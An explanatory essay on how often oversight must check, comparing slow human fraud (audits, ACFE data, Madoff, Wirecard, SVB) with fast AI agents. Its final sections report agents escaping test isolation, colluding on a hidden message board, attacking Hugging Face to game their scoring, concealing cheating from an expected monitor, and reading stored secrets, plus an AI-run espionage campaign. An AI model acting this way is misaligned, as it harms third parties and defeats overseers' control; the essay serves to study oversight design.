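# Periodic audits, slow human fraud and fast AI systems: how often oversight has to look

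## How periodic audits work and why speed matters to them

A periodic audit examines records or conduct at set intervals, such as once a year, after the events it covers. The best-known kind is the annual audit of a company's accounts by an outside accounting firm, but tax authorities, food inspectors and bank supervisors work in a similar way. They check only part of what happened, which costs far less than watching everyone all the time. Periodic audits work fairly well against human fraud, partly because it usually takes months or years.

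That last condition may not hold for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser, a command line or a trading account to pursue a task over many steps. An agent can send as many invoices in an hour as a clerk could in a year. Anyone scheduling inspections of AI agents therefore needs to know what inspectors can still catch in time if they check only periodically and look at only part of the record.

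### An annual audit from plan to opinion

A manufacturer whose shares trade on a US exchange and whose financial year ends on 31 December must publish yearly accounts with an outside auditor's opinion on them. The auditor follows standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which covers an auditor's general responsibilities, requires the auditor to plan and perform the work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud.

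Planning starts before the year is over. The audit team works out where the accounts could go wrong (sales booked too early, stock that does not exist, payments for nothing) and sets a materiality threshold, roughly the size at which a misstatement could influence a reasonable investor's judgment. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, the team also sets a tolerable misstatement for individual accounts, so that small errors do not add up to a large one unnoticed. A misstatement below the threshold can still matter because of its circumstances, such as a conflict of interest in a related-party deal. Suppose the team sets materiality at $500,000 for this company.

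The company made 10,000 payments during the year, too many for the team to read, so it uses sampling, which means examining some of the records and drawing a conclusion about all of them. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines sampling as applying an audit procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account balance or class of transactions. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, says auditors sample internal controls (the company's own procedures for keeping its books right) because testing every occurrence of a control would be impractical. In January and February the team picks, say, 60 payments and asks for the order, invoice and proof of delivery behind each one.

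The auditor signs the report in March. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence has to decline to give an opinion, or resign. Where the audit also covers internal control, the auditor gives an opinion on whether material weaknesses exist as of one particular date. If a control failed in May and management repaired it by December, the failure need not affect that opinion.

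Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and auditors call the remaining chance that they approve materially wrong accounts "audit risk". They promise less about fraud than many shareholders probably suppose. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* defines fraud as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement, so it covers theft, including schemes that make a company pay for goods it never received, only if the theft leaves the accounts materially wrong. Even then, a properly planned and performed audit may miss it. People who commit fraud forge signatures, falsify electronic approvals or get an accomplice outside the company to confirm a false balance. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. A procedure that works well for finding honest mistakes may miss deliberate misstatements. Management is responsible for preventing, deterring and detecting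 fraud.

Auditors still have to look for fraud. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), the SEC, the US securities regulator that oversees the PCAOB, described fraud detection as a critical part of the auditor's role as gatekeeper. But looking for fraud during an audit differs from a forensic investigation, and *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, by the accounting firm Crowe, notes that the revised international standard on fraud keeps the two separate.

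Internal auditors, who are usually company employees, test procedures during the year and report to the company's board. PCAOB inspectors check the outside auditors. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 issuers (companies with publicly held securities) and generally at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Congress set these intervals by statute (*15 USC 7214*, reproduced by OpenJurist), and the PCAOB may adjust them by rule. Six firms qualify for yearly inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Like auditors, inspectors review only a selection of the work, reading portions of some audits chosen mostly by risk and otherwise at random.

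Each layer also works later than the one below it. The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six firms on 13 August 2026. For a company whose financial year follows the calendar, the latest finished audit that inspectors could read in 2025 covered 2024, so even the most recent payment in those accounts was more than nineteen months old when the results came out.

### A false invoice every week

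A dishonest clerk in the manufacturer's accounts department could enter a $2,000 invoice from a fictitious supplier every Monday from the start of April, and the company would pay it that Friday into a bank account the clerk controls. By 31 December the clerk would have taken $78,000 in 39 payments. This is far below the $500,000 that the auditors treat as material, so their duty to obtain reasonable assurance hardly covers the theft. A random sample of 60 payments out of 10,000 would miss all 39 about four times in five.

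Suppose the auditors are lucky and one of the false invoices turns up in their sample. They ask for the delivery note, and there isn't one. By now it is early March and the clerk has made 48 payments. Two more go out during the two weeks management takes to confirm the suspicion and block the account, bringing the loss to $100,000.

Four lengths of time describe this case, and they apply equally well to much faster ones.

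| Term | Meaning | The clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
| Check interval | Time between one check and the next | One year |
| Harm window | Time from the first detectable step of misconduct to the point where the harm is done | Four days for a single payment; about 25 weeks for a loss of $50,000 |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of misconduct to its discovery | 48 weeks |
| Response time | Time from discovery to the moment the activity stops | Two weeks |

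The harm window is difficult to set because someone has to decide which harm counts. If the company cannot tolerate losing even $2,000, the window is the four days between Monday's entry and Friday's payment, and an annual or monthly audit will not reliably catch the fraud in time. If the company can tolerate small losses but not a loss of $50,000, the window is about 25 weeks. The annual audit still came too late for that, but a quarterly check would have been early enough if it had caught the clerk at the first opportunity. The company would then have made at most 13 payments before discovery and two more during the response, for a total loss of at most $30,000.

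### Checking afterwards, meanwhile or beforehand

Besides shortening the check interval, the company could catch the clerk sooner by running a program each night that reviews every payment made that day and flags, for example, any new supplier whose bank details match an employee's. This is continuous monitoring, the automated review of all or nearly all activity while it happens or shortly afterwards. The program is called the monitor, and it is now often an AI model. Continuous monitoring can cut the detection delay from months to a day, but the response time stays at two weeks if management takes that long to act on an alert. Some systems therefore add an automatic halt, a rule that stops activity when a condition is met, without waiting for a person. For example, a rule could freeze payments to any supplier with no delivery on file.

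A pre-action check, which an action must pass before it takes effect, comes earlier still. For example, a payment system releases money only after it finds a matching order and delivery note. If the check works, the harm never begins, so the length of the harm window doesn't matter. However, every honest payment has to wait for the check too. A check on single actions can also miss a pattern, such as fifty invoices that each look in order but look odd side by side.

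Auditors can find patterns only in records that someone has kept. They need an audit trail, a record of actions complete enough to reconstruct what happened. In the clerk's case, a missing delivery note exposed the scheme because the company kept delivery notes for everything else.

### How speed alone can strain a rule

The clerk's payments would have been unlawful at any speed, but the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *Move Fast and Break Things* (2020) that even a lawful activity can strain the rules around it merely by becoming faster. For example, divorce proceedings were notionally public for a long time, but an employer or neighbour was unlikely to find a file while the only copy was on paper in a government office. Searchable databases removed the privacy that slow access to paper records had provided.

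Prices are a stronger example. Sellers have always watched their competitors' prices, but changing a price in response could once take weeks, and pricing programs do it almost instantly. If a rival will match any price cut at once, no seller gains by cutting, and prices may well rise in parallel. Competition law has traditionally required a meeting of minds between sellers. There may be none here, so the authorities may have no conspirators to prosecute even though customers pay roughly what a cartel would charge.

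Chesterman also examines high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. The US stock market began to collapse at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010. Within a quarter of an hour the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 1,000 points, almost a tenth of its value, and by three o'clock most shares were back at their earlier prices. Regulators took five months to produce an explanation. Police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader, almost five years after the crash. His automated program had pushed prices down by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. In the terms of the clerk's case, the harm window was about fifteen minutes, and the detection delay for Sarao's part was years.

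The crash fits the argument less well than the pricing programs do, because Sarao's manipulation would have been illegal at any speed. Chesterman grants that one could hardly blame the algorithms for it. His claims are also modest. He writes that speed "challenges" regulation, that many of the difficulties are practical rather than conceptual, and that the danger is that some harms become impossible to contain, stop or detect.

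He is pessimistic about the obvious remedy of slowing everything down. Artificial delays may be the only way to keep using regulatory tools built for a human timescale, but they threaten what makes fast systems valuable, and he thinks they are unsustainable while computers keep getting faster. He expects new rules and institutions instead, with AI systems doing some of the enforcement. That seems right for a whole economy, but less obviously right for one company that runs its own AI agents, because the company can delay a few dangerous actions and let everything else run at full speed.

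### What speed does to an audit

Much like the divorce file, the annual audit depends on slowness. If an AI agent with access to the payment system had the clerk's job and sent all fifty false payments in one afternoon, the loss would still be $100,000. But it would happen over a few hours instead of about 50 weeks, so even a weekly check would nearly always come after the last payment.

Speed matters a great deal if the aim of an audit is to limit damage. Auditors can prevent a harm only if detection delay plus response time is shorter than the harm window. Catching the clerk late still helped, because it ended a theft that would otherwise have cost the company $104,000 a year for as long as the clerk stayed. Discovering the agent's actions in March does not reduce the damage done that afternoon, though it may prevent a similar incident.

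Deterrence depends less on speed. A clerk who expects auditors to find false invoices eleven months later may decide not to submit the first one, however quickly the money could move, unless there is time to disappear before the auditors arrive. It is far from clear whether the prospect of an audit deters an AI agent, but it may well deter the people who deploy the agent and will have to answer for the loss.

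An audit can also explain what went wrong, and speed interferes least with this purpose. If the audit trail is complete, fifty payments made in one afternoon are no harder to trace than fifty made over a year. The work grows with the number of actions and the need to know their exact order, as suggested by the five months regulators spent examining half an hour of trading.

Someone designing an oversight schedule therefore has to determine, for each kind of harm, how long the harm window is and whether anyone can discover the misconduct and stop it before that window closes. If no one can, a pre-action check or an automatic halt has to prevent the harm. The periodic audit can still deter misconduct, explain what happened and address what the system might do next.

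## How long human fraud takes and what catches it

The clerk who sent the manufacturer a false invoice every Monday stole for 48 weeks before anyone noticed. Real workplace fraud lasts about as long, at least in the cases investigators find.

### What 2,402 cases show about time and money

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, published its first study of workplace fraud in 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on examiners' accounts of 2,402 cases they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In each case, someone misused a job for personal gain at the employer's expense, for example by padding expense claims or taking bribes from a supplier. The cases come from 143 countries and territories, with about 43% from the United States and Canada.

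The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000. Billing schemes, the category that includes the clerk's false invoices, lasted a median of 14 months and cost $90,000. Thefts of cash on the premises lasted a median of nine months, and expense fraud lasted 18. Financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately misstates the company's accounts, made up only 6% of cases, but it lasted a median of 24 months and cost $1 million.

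The longer a fraud had lasted, the more it had cost.

| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

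These durations measure how long the fraud went undetected, not how long the thief needed to commit it. A clerk who took everything on the first day and escaped notice for a year would presumably count as a twelve-month case.

The harm window also depends on how fast money is lost. The ACFE puts the loss at about $9,400 a month across all schemes. At that rate, an employer that can tolerate losing up to $50,000 would have a harm window of a little over five months, less than half the median detection delay. The window would be about five weeks for financial statement fraud, which the ACFE puts at $41,700 a month, and more than two years for false expense claims, at $1,900 a month.

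These rates are rough. For the individual schemes, they are the median loss divided by the median duration, so they describe a typical case as a whole and don't show how much one more month would cost. A thief taking $9,400 a month would need almost ten years to reach the $1.115 million that employers typically lost in the longest frauds. Some thieves probably grow bolder with time. Senior people also steal more and go undetected for longer. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $20,700 a month, compared with eight months and $6,300 a month for ordinary employees.

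### Why people steal slowly

The clerk could have sent a single invoice for $100,000 in the first week, but a payment of that size usually needs a manager's approval and stands out in the accounts, while one for $2,000 looks like all the others. To take a large sum unnoticed, a person has to take small amounts and wait between them. This explanation is partly inference, because the ACFE does not ask offenders why they take their time, but several of its figures are consistent with it.

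One limit on human fraud is the amount of paperwork involved. Offenders created false physical documents in 39% of the cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. They created electronic files in 28% of cases and altered them in 28%, and only 11% of cases involved no concealment. Each false invoice needs a plausible supplier and date and has to match the other records on file, which limits how many someone can forge by hand in spare moments at work.

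Thieves also need access, which usually comes with trust. Employees who had worked for the victim for less than a year caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. A new clerk may not have authority to approve anything and probably doesn't know which checks the department skips when it is busy.

If one employee enters payments and another approves them, a thief may need an accomplice. Recruiting one is dangerous, because anyone who hears the proposal can refuse and report it. This risk may delay or prevent many frauds, but the ACFE's figures don't measure that delay, because they count from the start of the fraud. Once under way, group frauds apparently get caught no sooner than those by one person. Frauds by one person, by two people and by three or more all lasted a median of 12 months, but groups of three or more stole $27,000 a month,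 nearly six times as much as a lone offender.

Fear of punishment is another reason to be cautious. Employers dismissed 68% of the offenders and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. An employee with a salary and a reputation to lose has good reason to try one small theft and wait to see whether anyone reacts, but less reason to wait if they plan to leave the country next week.

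### How slowness helps the overseer

A slow fraud gives auditors several chances to catch it. If the clerk had carried on for years, 52 of the company's 10,000 payments each year would have been for false invoices. A random sample of 60 payments from one year would include at least one of them about 27% of the time. The chance that at least one yearly sample had included a false invoice would rise to about 61% after three years and about 79% after five. So even a weak check becomes fairly likely to succeed if the thief keeps going and the auditors recognise a false invoice when they see one. But the company would lose $312,000 to the clerk in the first three years.

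Slow fraud also gives other people time to notice it. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the ACFE's study, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. A colleague may see that one supplier never telephones, or a customer may receive a bill for something already paid for. But people need time to become suspicious, rule out innocent explanations and decide to risk an accusation. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who may also need persuading.

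| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

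External auditors caught few of the frauds, even though 83% of the victims had outside auditors for their accounts. Most theft by employees is too small to reach the auditors' materiality threshold. Three-quarters of the frauds they did find had cost at least $104,000, the median loss for the whole study.

A fraud that lasts months may also change the thief's behaviour. According to the ACFE, 84% of offenders showed at least one behavioural warning sign. A well-known one is refusing to take holidays, and the ACFE reports a median loss of $250,000 in such cases. The clerk has to enter an invoice every week and answer any questions about it, so a colleague who covers the desk for a fortnight might well discover the scheme. Some employers therefore make holidays compulsory or rotate staff between jobs. Frauds at those organisations lasted a median of eight months, compared with 12 elsewhere.

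Warning signs are less useful for prediction than the 84% suggests. Examiners recorded them once they knew, or thought they knew, who was guilty. Plenty of honest employees also skip their holidays or have money troubles, and the ACFE has no figures for them.

### The frauds that nobody found

The ACFE can study only the frauds that someone detected, so its figures don't establish that human fraud usually runs for about a year and then a colleague reports it. A scheme that began in 2015 and is still running does not appear in the data, so the true durations may be considerably longer. Quick thefts may be missing too, because a clerk who takes $5,000 once and resigns the next day may never attract an examiner's attention. The study is good evidence that the frauds people catch and investigate have usually lasted for months, but much weaker evidence that human fraud in general is slow.

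The examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, which the ACFE scales up to more than $5.5 trillion worldwide. This is a professional guess, since nobody has a direct count of the losses, and the ACFE says the full extent of fraud may never be measurable.

External auditors found frauds after 18 months and automated monitoring found them after seven, but a company that replaced auditors with monitoring could not count on saving 11 months, because the two methods tend to catch different frauds. A monitoring program can flag a duplicate payment on the day someone makes it but may miss a false contract that the chief executive signed. External auditors also do much of their work after the year-end, which explains some of their delay.

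Among victim organisations with at least 100 employees, 58% used proactive data monitoring, compared with 17% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also far more likely to have a hotline for tips, fraud training and an internal audit department. If their frauds end sooner, it is hard to know which of these measures is responsible.

The ACFE compared organisations with and without each of 18 controls and found that the median loss was lower with every control. Organisations that proactively monitored their data had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for those that didn't, and their frauds typically lasted nine months rather than 16. The figures for surprise audits were similar. But organisations with a code of conduct also had half the median loss of those without one. A code is unlikely to halve theft by itself, and the few organisations without one probably lack many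 other safeguards too.

The ACFE's claim that employees whose organisations gave them fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud is weaker still. It is based on the fact that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so about two-thirds of the whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference.

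The ACFE's figures are consistent with continuous monitoring finding some frauds sooner than a yearly audit would, but they don't show how much sooner a particular company would find them.

### Madoff and Wirecard

Some frauds last so long that they should have been easy to catch. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the SEC received six credible complaints about his business and carried out three examinations and two investigations, according to its inspector general's findings as quoted in Truthdig's *SEC Missed Multiple Opportunities to Bust Madoff*. The inspector general concluded that the SEC could have uncovered the scheme well before the confession if it had followed up properly at any time from June 1992.

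The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that staff had financial or other improper connections with Madoff that influenced their work. International Business Times' *SEC fumbled 5 Madoff probes, report finds* reports that examiners noticed contradictions in what he told them. Enforcement staff caught him in lies but then accepted his explanations.

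The calculation for the clerk assumed that each year's sample was an independent chance to find the fraud. Five inquiries into Madoff were not independent, because the staff kept relying on his word instead of getting evidence he did not control. His firm apparently executed none of the trades it reported during perhaps 13 of the scheme's 20 or so years, according to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*. A single inquiry might have exposed the fraud if the staff had asked the supposed counterparties to confirm those trades.

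Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020, days after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The money was supposed to be in trustee accounts at two Philippine banks, but both banks said that the documents for those accounts were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018.

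More frequent visits of the same kind would probably not have helped much in either case. An examiner who accepts a forged document or a smooth explanation at a yearly visit may also accept it at a monthly one. Someone designing a schedule should therefore ask what each check verifies before deciding how often to repeat it.

### A bank run in eight hours

People can also do damage very quickly. On 8 March 2023, the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced a large loss on its securities and a plan to raise new capital. In eight hours the next day, depositors asked to withdraw about $42 billion, nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits, according to the state regulator, the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI, 2023). The bank's managers expected depositors to withdraw over $100 billion more the following day, but the DFPI closed the bank first.

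Earlier bank runs were much slower. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review cites estimates that depositors withdrew about $10 billion over eight days from Wachovia in 2008 and $19 billion over 16 days from Washington Mutual. SVB's depositors asked to withdraw more than thirty times as much in one day as either bank lost on an average day of its run.

The run was fast partly because it was not a fraud. The depositors were entitled to their money, so they had no documents to forge, no punishment to fear and no accomplices to keep quiet. They also knew one another, as many belonged to the same network of venture capital investors and technology firms, and they had a strong reason to hurry. People in that position can empty a bank in two days, though the same people might take a year to steal $100,000.

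Whether a regulator could have acted in time depends on when the harm window opened. The more convincing account is the Federal Reserve's, which describes a long build-up of weakness at SVB. The bank had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, and from July 2022 it repeatedly failed its internal tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding. The depositors' sudden withdrawals were so destructive because the bank had been vulnerable for so long. The DFPI (2023), in its order closing the bank, instead described SVB as in sound financial condition before 9 March. On that view, the harm window was about a day, and no periodic examination could have helped.

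Supervisors had seen much of this. In November 2021, 16 months before SVB failed, they sent it six formal findings about how it managed liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals). They added three on governance and risk management in May 2022 and one on interest rate risk in November 2022. The bank had 31 open findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers.

Supervisors were much slower to act on what they knew. They rated SVB's liquidity satisfactory in August 2022 despite their own findings. They spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they delivered it. They also planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk but did not finish in time. Because the rules gave growing banks long transition periods, SVB would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. The Federal Reserve concluded that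 its approach had been "too deliberative" and that staff kept gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated.

In the terms of the clerk's case, supervisors had a harm window of at least 16 months and discovered important problems near its start, but their response time took up the rest. More frequent examinations might have produced more findings without making anyone act sooner.

The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges the review's limits, including that it was written in under seven weeks and with hindsight. The Federal Reserve later hired a consultancy, Starling Advisory Group, to look again, and Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports Starling's finding that supervisors knew or should have known of the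 main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the failure. Starling attributed the delay partly to staff who thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion over who had authority to decide.

The two reviews disagree about the causes. The first blamed part of the delay on a looser regulatory approach after 2018, and the second did not. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had already questioned Starling's connections to a former Federal Reserve official, said the second review appeared to "rewrite history". The first review also said social media had fuelled the run, but analysts at Charles River Associates found no evidence that social media had even sped it up.

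In October 2026 Bowman said that supervisors had issued 54 findings between 2019 and the bank's failure and that none addressed its core interest rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This is hard to reconcile with the liquidity findings of November 2021, though Bowman may have meant that those findings concerned the bank's planning and procedures more than the danger that depositors would leave. The two reviews still agree on the main point, that supervisors had the information and acted too late.

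The Federal Reserve now requires monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. These reports could make a real difference to a weakness that builds up over a year, if the senior supervisors act on them, but they can do little about a run that lasts eight hours. A bank facing such a run must already have a way to borrow large sums at once, and SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility in 2022. The Federal Reserve judged that better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but might have made its failure more orderly.

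## How fast AI agents act, adapt and coordinate

An AI agent can be quick to take single actions, to find a way round an obstacle and to join other agents in a common effort. The clerk, by contrast, sent one invoice a week, could not get round a missing delivery note and worked alone.

Anyone scheduling checks on AI agents needs to know separately how fast the agents act, adapt and coordinate. The speed of single actions determines how much can happen between two checks, the speed of adaptation how long a fix will work, and the speed of coordination how soon one agent's misconduct spreads to hundreds. Much of the evidence comes from two hacking campaigns, one that people directed and one in which AI agents that a company was testing attacked another company without being asked to.

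### Several requests a second

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected hackers using its coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a small number of successful intrusions. At the busiest point the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published a figure of thousands per second and corrected it a day later. No human hacker could match even the corrected rate, but it covers several copies of Claude working on several targets at once, so a single agent was presumably slower.

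Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. The hackers supervised their agents much as a manager approves payments.

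The people running the campaign also had to check Claude's work carefully, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes supplied login details that did not work. The campaign therefore progressed more slowly than one would think from the number of requests. Anthropic took ten days to map the whole operation, but it banned accounts as it identified them.

The other campaign ran more slowly on average. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the victim's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July 2026 and 14:14 on 13 July, or one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. At that pace, an agent would get through the manufacturer's 10,000 yearly payments in about two and a half days. The average combines the work of many agents and leaves out any actions the investigators could not recover, so it is a poor guide to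 one agent's top speed.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got past that isolation.

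In August, OpenAI published a technical report on what followed. On the same day METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study it conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR, many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and they looked for a way to cheat the automated scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

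The warning signs began two months earlier, during training. All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent posted a message to others through an internal software service | |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the run and advised that the run need not stop |
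| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service unavailable | OpenAI investigated, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, using a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
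| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03; staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

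The dates give the following delays, with the compromise counted from 04:38 on 11 July, when an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | Internal team's observation | About 14 days |
| Internal team's observation | Compromise of Hugging Face | About 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Compromise of Hugging Face | About 14 days |
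| Agents' return to the internet on 8 July | Compromise of Hugging Face | About 77 hours |
| Compromise of Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert on 19 July | More than 8 days |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Staff start stopping the runs | About 5½ hours |

If the misconduct began when the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, OpenAI took about eleven and a half days to detect it, several times the 77-hour harm window. Even then, the 19 July alert concerned the break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

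The response took five and a half hours, which is fast by a bank supervisor's standards, but the agents kept working during that time. At 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, they were reading 956 stored secrets (passwords, access keys and the like), including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Getting round an obstacle

The early July repair shows how fast the agents adapted. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online at 01:16 on 6 July, with the known weaknesses closed. METR's records of the new test runs begin at around 21:00 on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again roughly three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. Other runs may have started earlier on 7 July, because METR's records cover only agents that later used the message board, but the repair still lasted at most about 24 hours after testing resumed.

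Progress against Hugging Face was slower. By 09:41 on 10 July, an agent had found working login credentials for the platform and shared them. Other agents then spent the rest of the day trying to open private datasets. Some dataset owners approved their requests, others did not reply, and Hugging Face turned some agents away as bots. It took about 19 hours for an agent to find another way to obtain internal data. Eleven and a half hours after that, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

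The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of finding one another, and they could have submitted them on the first night and received full marks. Their written reasoning shows that they held back because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, a check OpenAI had not installed. They spent much of the next four days on ways to fool the program, and METR found no sign that they had a general method by 13 July.

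The agents could therefore get around a real barrier in hours but also waste days trying to get around one that didn't exist. This offers an overseer only limited reassurance, because the wasted effort led the agents to Hugging Face.

Agents were most likely to look for a workaround when they had plenty of time and a task they had little chance of solving. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents given more time to work were more likely to join the board. A test that stops after an hour may therefore reveal no problem with a model that would misbehave on the second day.

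Agents can also adapt over weeks, through training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Training rewards a model for success, and some of the successes had come from breaking the rules. The rebuild of 6 July wiped the old message board, but a software fix does not remove habits a model has already learned, and the research model had trained while agents were using that board. OpenAI thinks this kind of training probably made the model quicker to think of creating a new one.

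### From one agent to hundreds

The main message board of July began at about 23:00 on 8 July, when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. METR found that after three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, an average of one every nine seconds. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

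Most of those 700 joined in a single day. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could obtain data from Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

The agents on the board faced little of the risk that a human thief takes in recruiting an accomplice. METR found that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, and some asked in their reasoning whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Others joined experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results would help the other agents, whereas few employees would give up their job to help a colleague learn how the auditors work.

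Some of the coordination happened too fast for a person to intervene. In one exchange, an agent announced a risky step, gave the other agents about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

Other parts were surprisingly slow. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board did so on the evening of 9 July and never received a message in it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and the practice took roughly eight more hours to spread. Agents also overwrote one another's work and argued about who was in charge. The attack depended heavily on a few coordinators. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and METR does not know why. By early that morning all eleven coordinators METR had identified were gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell steeply. The damage might well have been greater without that interruption.

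These figures are good estimates, but METR warns against treating them as exact. It had to reconstruct most of the times and relied on AI models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it notes otherwise.

### A harm that took days

The agents acted within seconds and organised themselves within hours, but they took days to cause harm. They had to find out what Hugging Face held, get access, and try something else when an attempt failed, and the delays at each stage added up to much more than the time the actions took. How long the clerk's theft lasted also had little to do with how fast the clerk typed.

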